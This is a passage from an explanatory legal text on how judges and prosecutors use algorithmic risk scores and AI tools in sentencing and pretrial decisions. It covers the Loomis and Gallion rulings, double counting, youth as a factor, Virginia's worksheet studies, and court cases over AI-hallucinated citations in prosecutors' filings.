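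In *Payne v. State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated that order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side had drafted. The Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required her to take 12 extra hours of legal education, and admonished her and her office. Two justices dissented from the criticism of the office because the district attorney had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The court also urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, since a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

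If a prosecutor's sentencing memorandum includes a wrong score or an invented "typical sentence", the judge could repeat it in the reasons for the sentence. That mistake would be harder to catch than a false citation, because anyone with a legal database can look up a case, but checking a score requires the completed assessment.

In August 2025, Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit legal group, challenged the detention of defendant Kyle Kjoller in Nevada County, California. The district attorney's response became part of the dispute. It cited eight cases, but three did not exist and the prosecutor misdescribed three others, according to Toral (2026) in *California Courts Send Clear Message*.

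The defence alleges that a prosecutor and her supervisor then called the public defender, insisted that the cases were real and asked him to withdraw his request for sanctions. The supervisor also suggested that the public defender might face discipline for the request, according to the petition described in the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. The office later blamed "scrivener's errors". The ABA Journal's *1 prosecution brief had AI hallucinations, but other issues were human error* reported that the district attorney attributed the problems in only one of four disputed briefs to AI. By February 2026 the office had conceded that the false citations in Kjoller's case bore "all the markings" of AI errors, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*.

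The Court of Appeal at first refused sanctions without explanation. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court unanimously told it to reconsider, according to the Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief* (2026). In August the Court of Appeal appointed a judge to investigate. Days earlier, Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor in the office, had said in a sworn declaration that her supervisor refused to let her immediately report the mistakes and apologise. She also said the supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). Maxwell was trying to avoid sanctions herself, so her account needs to be checked. The office has since said it has taken corrective measures and will work with the court-appointed investigator, according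 to CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*.

Maxwell also said that she could not tell which errors came from AI and which from her own drafting or the effects of illness. Keeping the original AI output would have made this easier to work out. MacKenzie and Wallace recommend keeping the original file, the tool's name and version, the settings and the output whenever AI processes evidence. Prosecutors should keep the same records when software suggests a sentence.

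It is hard to know how common these mistakes are among prosecutors. The researcher Damien Charlotin has counted more than 130 California court filings with AI-related falsehoods, and the Los Angeles Times described the Nevada County filings as among the few known examples from public prosecutors in the country. California's public defenders argue that prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to come to light. If they are right, the small number of known cases is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare.

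Prosecutors cannot leave the checking entirely to support staff. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a civil case decided in July 2026, a California lawyer had planned to have his paralegal verify quotations supplied by AI. The appeal court held that this plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because the lawyer must read the authorities himself. The court also thought he should have been suspicious when the AI produced quotations that made exactly the point he wanted but that he had not found in his own earlier research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reproduces the passage. A prosecutor should be similarly careful when a program recommends exactly the sentence he or she had hoped to justify.

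The opinion also quotes State Bar guidance that lawyers must correct any errors or misleading statements they have made to the court, whether or not AI produced them. So if the defence shows that a score is wrong, a prosecutor who has already cited it needs to tell the judge, without waiting to see whether the judge relies on it.

Some courts also expect lawyers to disclose that they used AI. In February 2026, a Wisconsin judge sanctioned Kenosha County's district attorney, Xavier Solis, over a filing with false citations and undisclosed AI use (Newser, *Judge Blasts DA Over AI 'Hallucinations' in Filing*, 2026). Solis conceded a "citation error" and said his office had added new checks (Hoodline, *Kenosha judge smacks DA after bogus AI citations blow break in cases*, 2026). Georgia's Supreme Court, by contrast, said it had no rule against responsible use of AI. A prosecutor therefore needs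 to know the local rule. Even where no rule requires it, a prosecutor would be wise to disclose that a program helped produce a proposed sentence, because the defence cannot test a calculation it does not know about.

### Reviewing old sentences

Prosecutors can also use algorithms to find people who may deserve a shorter sentence. Redo.io offers a free database of individual prison sentences. It says that it uses models to identify people serving excessive terms for non-serious offences, and that it recommends their cases to public defenders and district attorneys for review. It also works with the Three Strikes Project at Stanford Law School, and offers lawyers a separate tool for producing evidence of racial disparities in sentencing.

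Searches like these can help because an office with thousands of old cases cannot read every file, and a prisoner without a lawyer may not know that his sentence was unusually long. A false alarm mostly takes up a lawyer's time, because the original sentence stands unless a court changes it. A missed case can do more harm, since someone may serve years that a reviewer would have considered unnecessary. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for referral.

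The supplier Redo.io claims on its website that its product can evaluate hundreds of cases in seconds and "does not exacerbate racial, economic, and gender biases". The prosecutor should ask for the evidence behind these claims, and should ask how the model identifies excessive sentences. If it compares each sentence with the average for similar cases, it may miss people whose sentences were normal at the time but would now seem too harsh. It may also flag a long sentence that had a good explanation, such as injuries to a victim that the database does not record.

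Once the search tool flags a case, the prosecutor should get the original judgment and confirm the person's identity, offence, prior convictions and any enhancements, which are additions to the sentence for facts such as an earlier conviction. The prosecutor should then check that state law allows resentencing for this person. The court file should show what happened in the crime, and prison records may show what the person has done since. The victim may also have a right to be notified or heard. The search tool cannot do any of this work from sentencing data alone.

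A prosecutor should also not treat the absence of a referral as evidence that a sentence was fair. If the model did not flag a prisoner who asks for a shorter sentence, the reason may only be that his record was incomplete or his offence fell outside the search.

### A checklist for prosecutors

1. Find out what the law and the tool's own instructions allow the recommendation to be used for, and cite it for nothing else.
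2. Compare the recorded answers with the court files before making an offer or proposing a sentence.
3. Ask what outcome the tool predicts, how often it is right and whether anyone has tested it on a local population.
4. Give the defence the full assessment, along with any known information that might reduce the sentence, early enough to affect the plea.
5. Write down the reasons for the proposed sentence without mentioning the recommendation. If they do not support the sentence, change the proposal.
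6. Read every authority cited, keep the output of any AI tool and follow the local rule on disclosing its use.
7. If a mistake comes to light, tell the court and the defence immediately, and reconsider any offer or argument that relied on it.

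## Weighing the recommendation against the case and giving reasons

By the time of sentencing, a judge may have a score with correct answers from a well-tested tool, and a use for it that the law permits. The judge still has to decide what difference the score should make in this case. One way to do that has six steps:

1. Fix the legal range.
2. Reach a provisional sentence from the facts of the case, before reading the score.
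3. List what the score already counts.
4. List what it leaves out.
5. Decide what, if anything, the score changes.
6. Record the reasons.

### Which steps the law requires

Judges everywhere must impose a sentence that the statute allows. In Wisconsin, a state statute also requires them to give their reasons "in open court and on the record", as the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *State v. Gallion* (2004). *Gallion* also requires the judge to explain how each part of the sentence serves its purpose (quoted in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing Review*, 2004).

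The second step is mostly a proposal, since neither *Loomis* nor California's standard directs a judge to delay reading the score. But under the California Rules of Court, an assessment should not replace the court's "sound independent judgment", and *Loomis* requires reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. A judge who settles on a sentence before reading the score can be more confident of meeting both requirements.

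*Gallion* repeated two older Wisconsin rules, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender also excerpts. Judges should consider probation first. If they choose custody, they should impose the minimum consistent with protecting the public, the gravity of the offence and the defendant's need for rehabilitation. The judge therefore starts at the bottom of the range and needs a reason to move up.

The main argument for waiting to read the score is anchoring, in which a number seen earlier influences a later judgment. However, *Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, suggests that a judge may begin with the sentence they would have given anyway and then adjust it towards the score. If so, a provisional sentence will not cancel the score's influence, but it will let the judge see how far the sentence has moved and ask whether anything justifies the change.

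A judge needs the probation office's help to reach a provisional sentence before seeing the score, because the score is usually in the presentence report and the judge needs the rest of that report. The probation officer could put the assessment on a separate sheet at the back. A judge who has already seen the score can still write down what sentence the other facts support, but this is less reliable.

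The Wisconsin Supreme Court gives the third and fourth steps some indirect support. It expects judges to use discretion in assessing each defendant's score, just as corrections staff should disregard scores that are inconsistent with other factors. A judge can hardly do that without knowing what went into the score, but the court did not ask for a written list.

At the fifth step, a judge has a good deal of freedom within the rules on permitted uses. In *State v. Samsa* (2015), Wisconsin's court of appeals said that a judge could rely on some parts of a COMPAS assessment and reject others. Under the comment on California's standard, a judge may impose a disposition that the results do not support if the circumstances of the case justify it.

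### Facts counted twice

Double counting occurs when the same fact affects the sentence once directly and again through the score, as Loomis's record may have done.

Criminal history is the most common example. Frase, Roberts and colleagues report in *Criminal History Enhancements Sourcebook* that, in states with sentencing guidelines, a defendant's criminal history score is one of the two most important influences on his punishment. Suppose that guidelines recommend 6 to 12 months for a first offender and 12 to 18 months for someone with three convictions. A judge sentencing a man with three convictions sees a high risk score and chooses 18 months. His convictions put him in the higher range and also raised the risk score that led the judge to choose the top of it.

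The overlap is worse if the guideline range was also meant to reflect risk. When the U.S. Sentencing Commission created the criminal history category for the federal guidelines, it reviewed four existing scales for predicting crime, including the U.S. Parole Commission's. A federal judge who increases a sentence within the range because of a risk score may therefore be counting risk twice.

Some federal appeals courts use the term "double counting" more narrowly, to mean increasing punishment for the same harm under two parts of the guidelines. They permit it unless the guidelines forbid it. These decisions assume that the commission knew about the overlap when it wrote the rules, so they offer little support to a judge who adds a risk score without noticing which factors it includes.

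Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, are less worried about criminal history than about other factors. They reason that repeated offending suggests both greater blame and greater risk, so a score that includes it hides no reason for leniency. They are right that both effects go in the same direction, but the judge can still increase the sentence by too much, as in the 18-month example. The overlap therefore needs checking even when the score hides no reason for leniency.

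Using the same fact for two different decisions is usually harmless. A judge can treat three convictions as a reason for a longer prison term, then use a score based partly on those convictions to decide how closely to supervise the defendant after release. It becomes a problem when both uses increase the same part of the sentence.

### Youth as a reason for leniency and a sign of risk

Youth is a harder problem, because it affects blame and risk in opposite ways. Young people tend to be more impulsive and more easily led by their friends. Courts often treat these traits as reasons to blame them less, but the same traits make them more likely to offend again.

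Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a court with several aims may consider both effects. They object to a third, in which youth makes the defendant seem more blameworthy. They think this can happen by accident, because judges often associate dangerousness with bad character. If a judge reads "high risk" as a comment on the defendant's character, and the rating comes mainly from his age, the judge is blaming him for being young.

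Stevenson and Slobogin illustrate this with two imaginary defendants who could well get the same COMPAS score for violence. James is 18 and charged with possessing marijuana. He has a similar charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl is 40 and charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. If their scores were the same, the judge could not learn from the label how the two men differ.

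Stevenson and Slobogin analysed COMPAS scores from 4,020 pretrial cases in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. Age alone explained 57 percent of the variation in violence scores, while the criminal history variables explained about 20 percent. Age explained only 27 percent of the variation in general reoffending scores. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high for violence as 40-year-olds. Some of the effect may come from facts missing from the data, such as unemployment, which is more common among the young. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that this makes little practical difference, since young people get higher scores either way.

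The 57 percent figure measures how much of the variation between people's scores age accounts for. It does not mean that 57 percent of any one person's score comes from age, as a footnote in *Young and Dangerous* implies. A lawyer who wants to know how much age contributed to a client's score needs the points from the score sheet.

The points given for age vary a great deal between tools. On Virginia's 2017 worksheets for fraud and larceny, an 18-year-old received 21 more points than an otherwise identical 50-year-old, while three or more adult felony convictions added 15. The LSI-R, which the Indiana and Kansas courts considered, does not list age, but it includes related facts such as employment.

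Stevenson and Slobogin want each score to come with the three factors that contributed most to it. For James, these might be his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. For Carl, they would be the assault charge, his violent record and his time in prison. If a tool has about a dozen items or fewer, the report could list the points for every item. This would take very little work, and a judge could see at once that the two high ratings mean different things.

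A judge who knows a defendant's age may still not know how many points it added to the risk score. In a 2018 survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Slobogin cite, only 29 percent said they were "very familiar" with their risk tool, and 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Judges also seem to disagree about how age should affect a sentence. Wu and Spohn's 2009 review of about 60 studies found that older offenders received longer sentences in 40 percent of the studies and shorter ones in 57 percent.

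*Young and Dangerous* criticises the tools more severely. It argues that youth should not count against a defendant at sentencing at all, so telling the judge about its influence would not be enough. It relies on a series of U.S. Supreme Court decisions that limited the harshest punishments for people under 18 because they are less culpable and more capable of change. In one, *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court suggested that the prosecutor had overreached by telling the jury that the defendant's age of seventeen was frightening and the opposite of mitigating.

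The comment also raises a practical objection. Most tools predict only one to three years ahead, and people commit fewer crimes as they leave their early twenties. A judge who gives a 20-year-old ten years because of a three-year forecast may keep him in prison long after the forecast stops applying. This is a good argument against using youth to justify long sentences, even for someone who cares only about public safety.

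The broader claim is harder to accept in full. The Supreme Court decisions cover only offenders under 18, so a lawyer for a 22-year-old has to extend their reasoning or rely on local law. Stevenson and Slobogin note that some states have lenient provisions for offenders under 21 or 25, and that the federal guidelines allowed judges to consider youth in unusual cases. *Young and Dangerous* also accepts that a court may sometimes lock up a young offender who poses a significant risk to the public. To decide whether someone is that dangerous, a judge needs some estimate of risk, and an estimate that ignores age will probably be less accurate.

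A supporter of risk assessment could argue that if prison is partly for preventing crime, it makes sense to imprison people during the years when they commit most of it, but this follows only if incapacitation outweighs blame, and few sentencing systems always give it priority. Where the law forbids using a score to set the length of a sentence, the judge can mostly avoid the conflict by treating youth as a reason for leniency when setting the punishment and as a sign of risk when arranging supervision. Where risk may affect the length, as under the Model Penal Code, the judge has to decide which effect of youth carries more weight and should explain why.

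### What the score leaves out

The burglar in the example would have the same score whether he planned the break-in or an older friend persuaded him to carry the bags, and whether the owner lost a few hundred dollars or had to close the shop. His role and the harm he caused mainly affect how much punishment he deserves, so they belong in the provisional sentence. They give the judge little reason to doubt the forecast.

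The main factual dispute in Loomis's case was his role in the drive-by shooting, and answers about past arrests could not have helped the trial judge decide who was driving. The judge found the State's account more consistent with the facts and treated the shooting charges as a "serious, aggravating factor".

Other omissions do affect risk. A defendant may have finished drug treatment, moved away from the people he used to offend with, or begun caring for a child. These facts can justify an override unless the tool already includes them, in which case the assessor should update the answer and recalculate the score. A new job would take one point off the burglar's total, leaving him at 5, still in the medium band.

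Remorse could bear on both blame and risk, but it is hard to assess because every defendant has an incentive to show it. Paying back the victim before the hearing is better evidence than an apology in court. The judge should still consider whether the defendant could afford to pay, since a poorer defendant may be just as sorry.

### Sentencing the burglar

The law in the invented case allows any sentence from probation to 24 months in prison. The corrected score of 6 has three components:

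| Item | Points | How the judge has already considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 3 | As a reason for leniency |
| Two prior convictions | 2 | As a reason for a heavier sentence |
| Unemployed | 1 | As a need that supervision could address |

Half of the defendant's points come from his age. Without them he would have 3 points and be rated low instead of medium. This does not show that his real risk is the low band's 15 percent, because anyone under 25 with even one prior conviction scores at least 5 on this instrument, so the low band contains nobody like him.

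The score contains no fact that the judge did not already have. Its contribution is the estimated re-arrest rate for people with this rating, which few judges could work out for themselves. A reasoned decision could use that estimate as follows (the wording and the new facts are also invented):

> "The range is probation to 24 months in prison. The shop was empty, nobody was hurt and the defendant has begun to repay the owner. His two theft convictions make this more serious than a first offence, but he is 22 and nothing in his record suggests he would fail on probation. Before reading the risk assessment, I had decided on two years of probation with monthly reporting, and the assessment does not change my choice of probation or its length. The corrected score is medium. Of 100 people with that rating, police re-arrested 30 within two years, 6 of them for violence. Half his points come from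 his age and two more from convictions I have already considered. I use the score only to have him report every two weeks for the first six months. He has no job, so he will also attend an employment programme."

This follows California's advice that the level of supervision should ordinarily match the level of risk, and that a court should order services to meet the defendant's needs. But closer supervision gives him more appointments to miss, and repeated violations could send him to prison, so the judge ends the extra reporting after six months.

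A downward override would be defensible if he had burgled the shop to pay for drugs and had since completed a four-month treatment programme with clean tests. The invented instrument has no item for drug use, so the judge could reasonably think that 30 percent overstates his risk and keep the monthly reporting. The judge could not calculate a new figure, because the 30 percent was probably based partly on people who had been through treatment too.

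An upward override would be defensible if police had found messages the defendant wrote after his arrest, setting a date for breaking into a second shop, and he admitted writing them. The judge could order electronic monitoring and forbid contact with the man who received the messages, although a medium rating would not normally call for either. The messages might even justify a prison term. In that case the judge should hear from the defence first, then give the messages as the reason for the sentence without relying on the score.

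Both overrides depend on a documented fact that bears on reoffending and that the score does not include. A judge's impression that the man looked sincere or sullen would not justify either.

A defective decision might be much shorter:

> "You are young, you have a record and the assessment shows that you are likely to reoffend. Probation is out of the question. Eighteen months."

A sentence of 18 months is within the range, and another judge might be able to justify it, but this judge has not. On these figures the man is not "likely" to reoffend, since police re-arrested only 30 of 100 people with his rating. The judge uses the score to choose prison, which California's standard advises against. The judge also cites the man's age and record alongside the score, although 5 of its 6 points already come from his age and record. The judge says nothing about the burglary itself and does not explain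 why the man needs 18 months instead of six.

### What adequate reasons contain

Under *Gallion*, a judge must name the objectives of the sentence, such as protecting the public or rehabilitating the defendant. The judge must then identify the relevant facts and factors and explain how they led to this sentence. A later Wisconsin appeal opinion quotes the rule that an "implied rationale" is no longer enough. The explanation must also cover the parts of the sentence. It should show why the conditions of probation, or the length of a prison term, will help to achieve the objectives.

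A defendant can demand only so much detail about how a judge reached a sentence. In *State v. Fisher* (2005), Edward Fisher argued that the judge should have stated how much weight each factor carried and how the factors produced a specific number of years. The appeal court held that he was not entitled to that, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing Review* (2005). The ruling is sensible, because a judge who said that remorse was worth exactly four months would be claiming false precision.

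To check for the independent reasons that *Loomis* requires, a reader can simply cross out every reference to the score and read what remains. The reasoned decision in the burglary case still explains the probation, and only the fortnightly reporting loses its support. The defective decision contains only "you are young, you have a record", which could describe thousands of people who should not go to prison for 18 months.

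Under *Fisher* and *Loomis* together, a score must not be the determinative factor in a sentence, but the judge does not have to say how much weight any factor had. A judge could therefore list the offence, the record and the score, and nobody could tell from the list whether the score decided the sentence.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson's separate opinion in *Loomis* would narrow this gap. She would require a judge who considers a risk tool to set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" about its relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She joined the majority opinion, but the majority did not adopt this requirement, so a Wisconsin lawyer can cite it as persuasive but not binding authority.

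She gave several reasons for the requirement. Research on the tools was mixed, and a judge who had to discuss that research would be more likely to keep up with it. The discussion would also give an appeal court something to review and allow the defendant and the public to understand the decision. She also regarded the requirement as an extension of the ordinary duty to explain a sentence.

The research she cited shows how such a discussion could affect the weight a judge gives a score. A 2014 study of prisoners returning to the community found that a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. A judge who knows this has good reason to suspect that a COMPAS score adds little to what is already in the file. But a 2012 New York study of people on probation reported accuracy of 71 percent. A judge who uses these studies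 should mention that neither concerned sentencing.

One objection is that trial judges lack the time and training to evaluate this research. The majority of the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that it was in no position to do so either. Abrahamson acknowledged that trial courts are busy and have few resources. She also thought her own court, which "needed all the help it could get", had made the problem worse by refusing, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe about how COMPAS worked.

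Her requirement is manageable if the lawyers do most of the preparation. The prosecution and defence can each describe the relevant study and its limits in a short memorandum, and the judge can respond in a few sentences. For the burglar, the judge would only need to say that a two-year study supports the 30 percent estimate, that the supplier has provided no separate rate for people who score exactly 6, and that the estimate is relevant to how often he should report. If neither side can supply a study, the judge can say so and give the score little or no weight.

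### "The same sentence without the score"

A judge protects a sentence on appeal by stating, as Loomis's judge did, that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. If the score made no difference, a new hearing would take time and end with the same result. The statement was especially effective against Loomis because his lawyer had conceded that there would be no challenge if the sentence had contained no reference to COMPAS. That left Loomis arguing that a judge should never consider the scores.

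Wisconsin courts reviewing a sentence look at the whole record, including hearings after the conviction, according to a 2004 appeal decision that the Wisconsin State Public Defender excerpts. A judge can therefore later supply a reason omitted at sentencing. But this also weakens the incentive to give full reasons at the original hearing, an incentive *Gallion* was meant to strengthen.

A judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score is hard to test because it concerns a sentencing that never took place. A judge can make it honestly and still be wrong, since people do not always notice how a number has influenced them. The scores could have mattered in Loomis's case if the judge had any doubt that supervision would fail before they "reinforced" his view. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight", although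 at sentencing he had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community.

Asking a second judge to sentence the defendant without the score would not show whether the score changed the sentence, because two judges can disagree for many other reasons. A comparison of thousands of sentences might show that scores influence judges in general, but not that a score changed this particular sentence.

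The provisional sentence from the second step is better evidence. If the judge reads it into the record and the final sentence differs only in how often the defendant reports, everyone can see what the score changed. If the provisional sentence was 12 months and the final one is 18, the defence can ask why it increased. Some judges will dislike the practice for that reason. It also depends on trust, because nobody can prove that the judge had not already seen the score. A judge may also stick to the first figure to avoid explaining a change.

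A judge who has no such note can at least say at the original hearing how the score affected the sentence. If the judge says, "Without the score I would have ordered monthly reporting," the defendant knows which part of the sentence to challenge if the score turns out to be wrong. "I would have imposed the same sentence anyway" is less useful because a judge can easily repeat it in every case.

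## How judges respond to recommendations in practice

Most of the research on how scores affect sentences comes from Virginia, the first state to make risk assessment a formal part of sentencing. Research on pretrial release includes a randomised trial, which is a stronger kind of evidence, but judges at that stage decide a narrower question.

### Virginia's nonviolent risk worksheet

Virginia has used its Nonviolent Risk Assessment statewide since 2002 as the diversion worksheet for larceny, fraud and drug felonies. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes how it works. Anyone with a violent record is ineligible. The preparer adds up points for age, gender, adult felony convictions, earlier incarceration and whether the person was already under legal restraint at the time of the offence. In drug cases, a juvenile record and a recent arrest or confinement also count. The original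 version also counted employment and marital status.

If the total is above the cut-off, the guideline sentence stands. If it is below, the judge can ignore the recommended alternative without giving a reason, because doing so doesn't count as departing from the guidelines.

### What changed after Virginia adopted it

The most detailed evaluation is Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a 2019 working paper that a journal published in revised form in 2024. It first compares defendants just below the cut-off with defendants just above it. Their scores were nearly the same, so any sudden difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Defendants who barely qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. This is good evidence that judges paid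 attention to the form, although it only applies to defendants near the cut-off.

The estimated overall effect is the change in sentences for eligible defendants between fiscal years 2001 and 2004, minus the change for other felony defendants over the same period. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced all felony sentences, such as a general move towards severity, but it assumes that sentences for the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

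The scheme was meant to keep low-risk people out of prison, but its overall effect was close to zero. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimated in their *Online Appendix* that the chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, sentences grew by 4 percent, and the chance of a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The reconviction estimate has a margin of error of about one point either way, so a large fall in reoffending is very unlikely. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer sentences to people with high scores, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

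Stevenson and Doleac considered three explanations for why reoffending did not fall. One was that prison might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but they found the opposite for up to seven years after sentencing. Another was that the worksheet might predict poorly. Its AUC was only 0.58, and a more elaborate model they built from much more data reached 0.59. A judge who ignored the worksheet therefore lost little information.

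The third explanation was that judges had goals other than preventing crime. They were often lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. They may have understood the risk but thought the young less to blame. Even so, the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 12 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent.

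Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores.

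Stevenson and Doleac also estimated how sentences in 2003 and 2004 differed by race, age and gender, holding the score, the guideline sentence and the judge constant. Sentences were about 12 percent longer for black defendants, 23 percent shorter for young defendants and 12 percent shorter for women. The figures for age and gender are harder to interpret because both were part of the score. A young man and an older man with equal scores must differ in something else, probably their records, and the guideline sentence may not capture all of that difference. Race was not part of the score, so this cannot explain the gap for black defendants, though judges may have known facts that were missing from the data.

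Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Even if they had followed every recommendation, the effect on incarceration would have depended on what sentences they gave instead. In one simulation, every low-risk defendant avoided custody and the incarceration rate fell by 19 percentage points. In another, low-risk defendants facing prison got a year in jail, higher-risk defendants got the average sentence for their score, and the rate rose by nearly 5 points. A court therefore has to decide what counts as an alternative sentence before it can predict a tool's effect.

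Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, and people just above a cut-off got sentences 34 percent longer than people just below it. But Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state adopted the tool. They suspected that a low score gave judges political cover for shorter sentences. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

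A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions seems more favourable. Tulane University's news release, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, reports that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny, but that racial bias persisted. These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because low-risk offenders can benefit while higher-risk offenders serve longer. The release also links following the recommendations to less reoffending, but this evidence is weaker because judges may have followed them mainly for people who already seemed likely to do well.

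### What Virginia's judges do and say

Garrett and Monahan counted what judges did with the worksheet in fiscal year 2016.

| Judge's decision | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative sentence | 1,433 (42%) | 941 (23%) |
| No alternative | 1,963 (58%) | 3,079 (77%) |

Judges went against the form's recommendation in 2,904 of 7,416 cases (39 percent), and about two-thirds of those decisions were harsher than recommended. Nearly half of the low-risk defendants who received an alternative sentence went to a local jail instead of a state prison. This was still a substantial benefit, since the jail terms were a year or less, while the median prison sentence for property and drug crimes was thirty months.

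Judges varied widely in how often they gave alternatives to low-risk defendants. One did so for 7 percent of them and another for 85 percent. Differences in cases or local services could explain some of this variation, but a defendant's chances of getting an alternative clearly depended a great deal on where he was sentenced and by whom.

The forms were missing in about 1,000 eligible cases. Those cases were more likely to involve a written plea agreement, and prosecutors had more often prepared the paperwork. Perhaps the lawyers had already settled the sentence and nobody saw a reason to calculate a score.

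In late 2017 and early 2018, Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought risk should count in sentencing drug and property offenders. About half said they always or almost always considered the worksheet, and another third said they usually did. But about a third relied mainly on their own experience to judge risk. One judge, who reported paying very little attention to the worksheets, compared using them to going to psychics.

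The judges complained most often about services. Seven in ten rated local alternatives to jail as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more of them would change their sentences. One described a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. Garrett and Monahan also found that judges imposed more alternatives in districts with more treatment available, which suggests that these answers were not just excuses. A judge who refuses to divert a drug user because no programme is within reach may agree with the forecast. More training on the score would not change that decision, although the existing training was only two slides in a presentation for new judges.

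Six in ten judges believed that requiring a written reason for refusing an alternative would lead to more alternatives. Two-thirds still opposed such a rule, and one judge said it would take 3 to 10 minutes per case. At that rate, explaining the 1,963 refusals in 2016 would have taken 98 to 327 hours across the state, or at most about two hours per judge. That seems little time to spend on learning why judges reject more than half of the recommendations for leniency.

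### Evidence from pretrial release

Judges deciding on pretrial release mainly have to predict whether a defendant will return to court and avoid new crimes. They should not consider punishment, because the defendant has not been convicted. This narrower task makes it easier to tell good overrides from bad ones, but findings about pretrial decisions may not apply to sentencing.

The Public Safety Assessment is a pretrial tool that uses nine factors based on static facts such as past convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases and was reported in 2023 and 2025. Judges who received the assessment followed it about 70 percent of the time. They were too strict with people who would not have reoffended, and too lenient with people who did, about as often as judges who did not receive it. This was true for men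 and women and across racial groups.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the cases hid a large effect. A small effect is still possible, because chance alone could produce a difference of around four percentage points if the two groups were about equal in size and 30 percent of people had a bad outcome.

The 70 percent figure can overstate the tool's influence because it includes cases in which judges would have made the same decision without it. If judges who never saw the assessment would have made the recommended decision in 65 percent of cases, for example, the tool would have changed very few decisions. Following it more often might not have helped either. One analysis found that following the tool's recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' actual decisions did.

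Some judges improve on an algorithm by overriding it. A 2025 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, examined overrides by 62 bail judges. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of people whom lenient judges released therefore gave some indication of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved if released.

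Some of the judges beat the algorithm, and they were more reluctant to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which was not an especially good predictor of misconduct. With only 62 judges, the pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a good override rests on a relevant fact that the tool lacks. It is also a reason not to assume that every fact that sounds relevant will improve a decision, since an address sounds relevant to whether someone will come back to court.

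A recommendation can also affect a judge without giving any new information. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a case in which bail judges kept getting the same predictions while the use of recommendations changed. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. This may be because judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if things go wrong, which resembles what Virginia's judges said about releasing people. Albright also reports in slides that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white ones.

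The effect of risk assessments on judges' decisions can fade quickly, as it did in Kentucky. The state required pretrial risk assessment in 2011 and switched to the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. According to Garrett and Monahan, who summarise a study of more than 1.5 million cases, release rates rose after each change and then fell again. A study with only six months of data would have reported a success and missed the decline. By 2015, release rates were lower than before the first change.

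New Jersey adopted the same tool, and its pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 people in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. One difference is that New Jersey gave judges a framework that connected scores to decisions. However, the state was also abandoning its money bail system, so the tool does not explain the whole decline.

### Whether a human decision-maker is enough protection

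Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this evidence that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see no sign of automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Judges often override the tools, and in Virginia the tools' influence declined.

Whether risk assessment has only a modest effect on judges' decisions depends on which studies one trusts. A 2019 review of 22 observational studies found that it reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. In a court that incarcerates half of its defendants, that would lower the rate to about 39 percent, a big change. But more than half of the studies had serious weaknesses, and a randomised trial found no effect on judges' errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right to give the trial more weight, though it tested only one pretrial tool and doesn't show how judges elsewhere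 would respond to a different tool.

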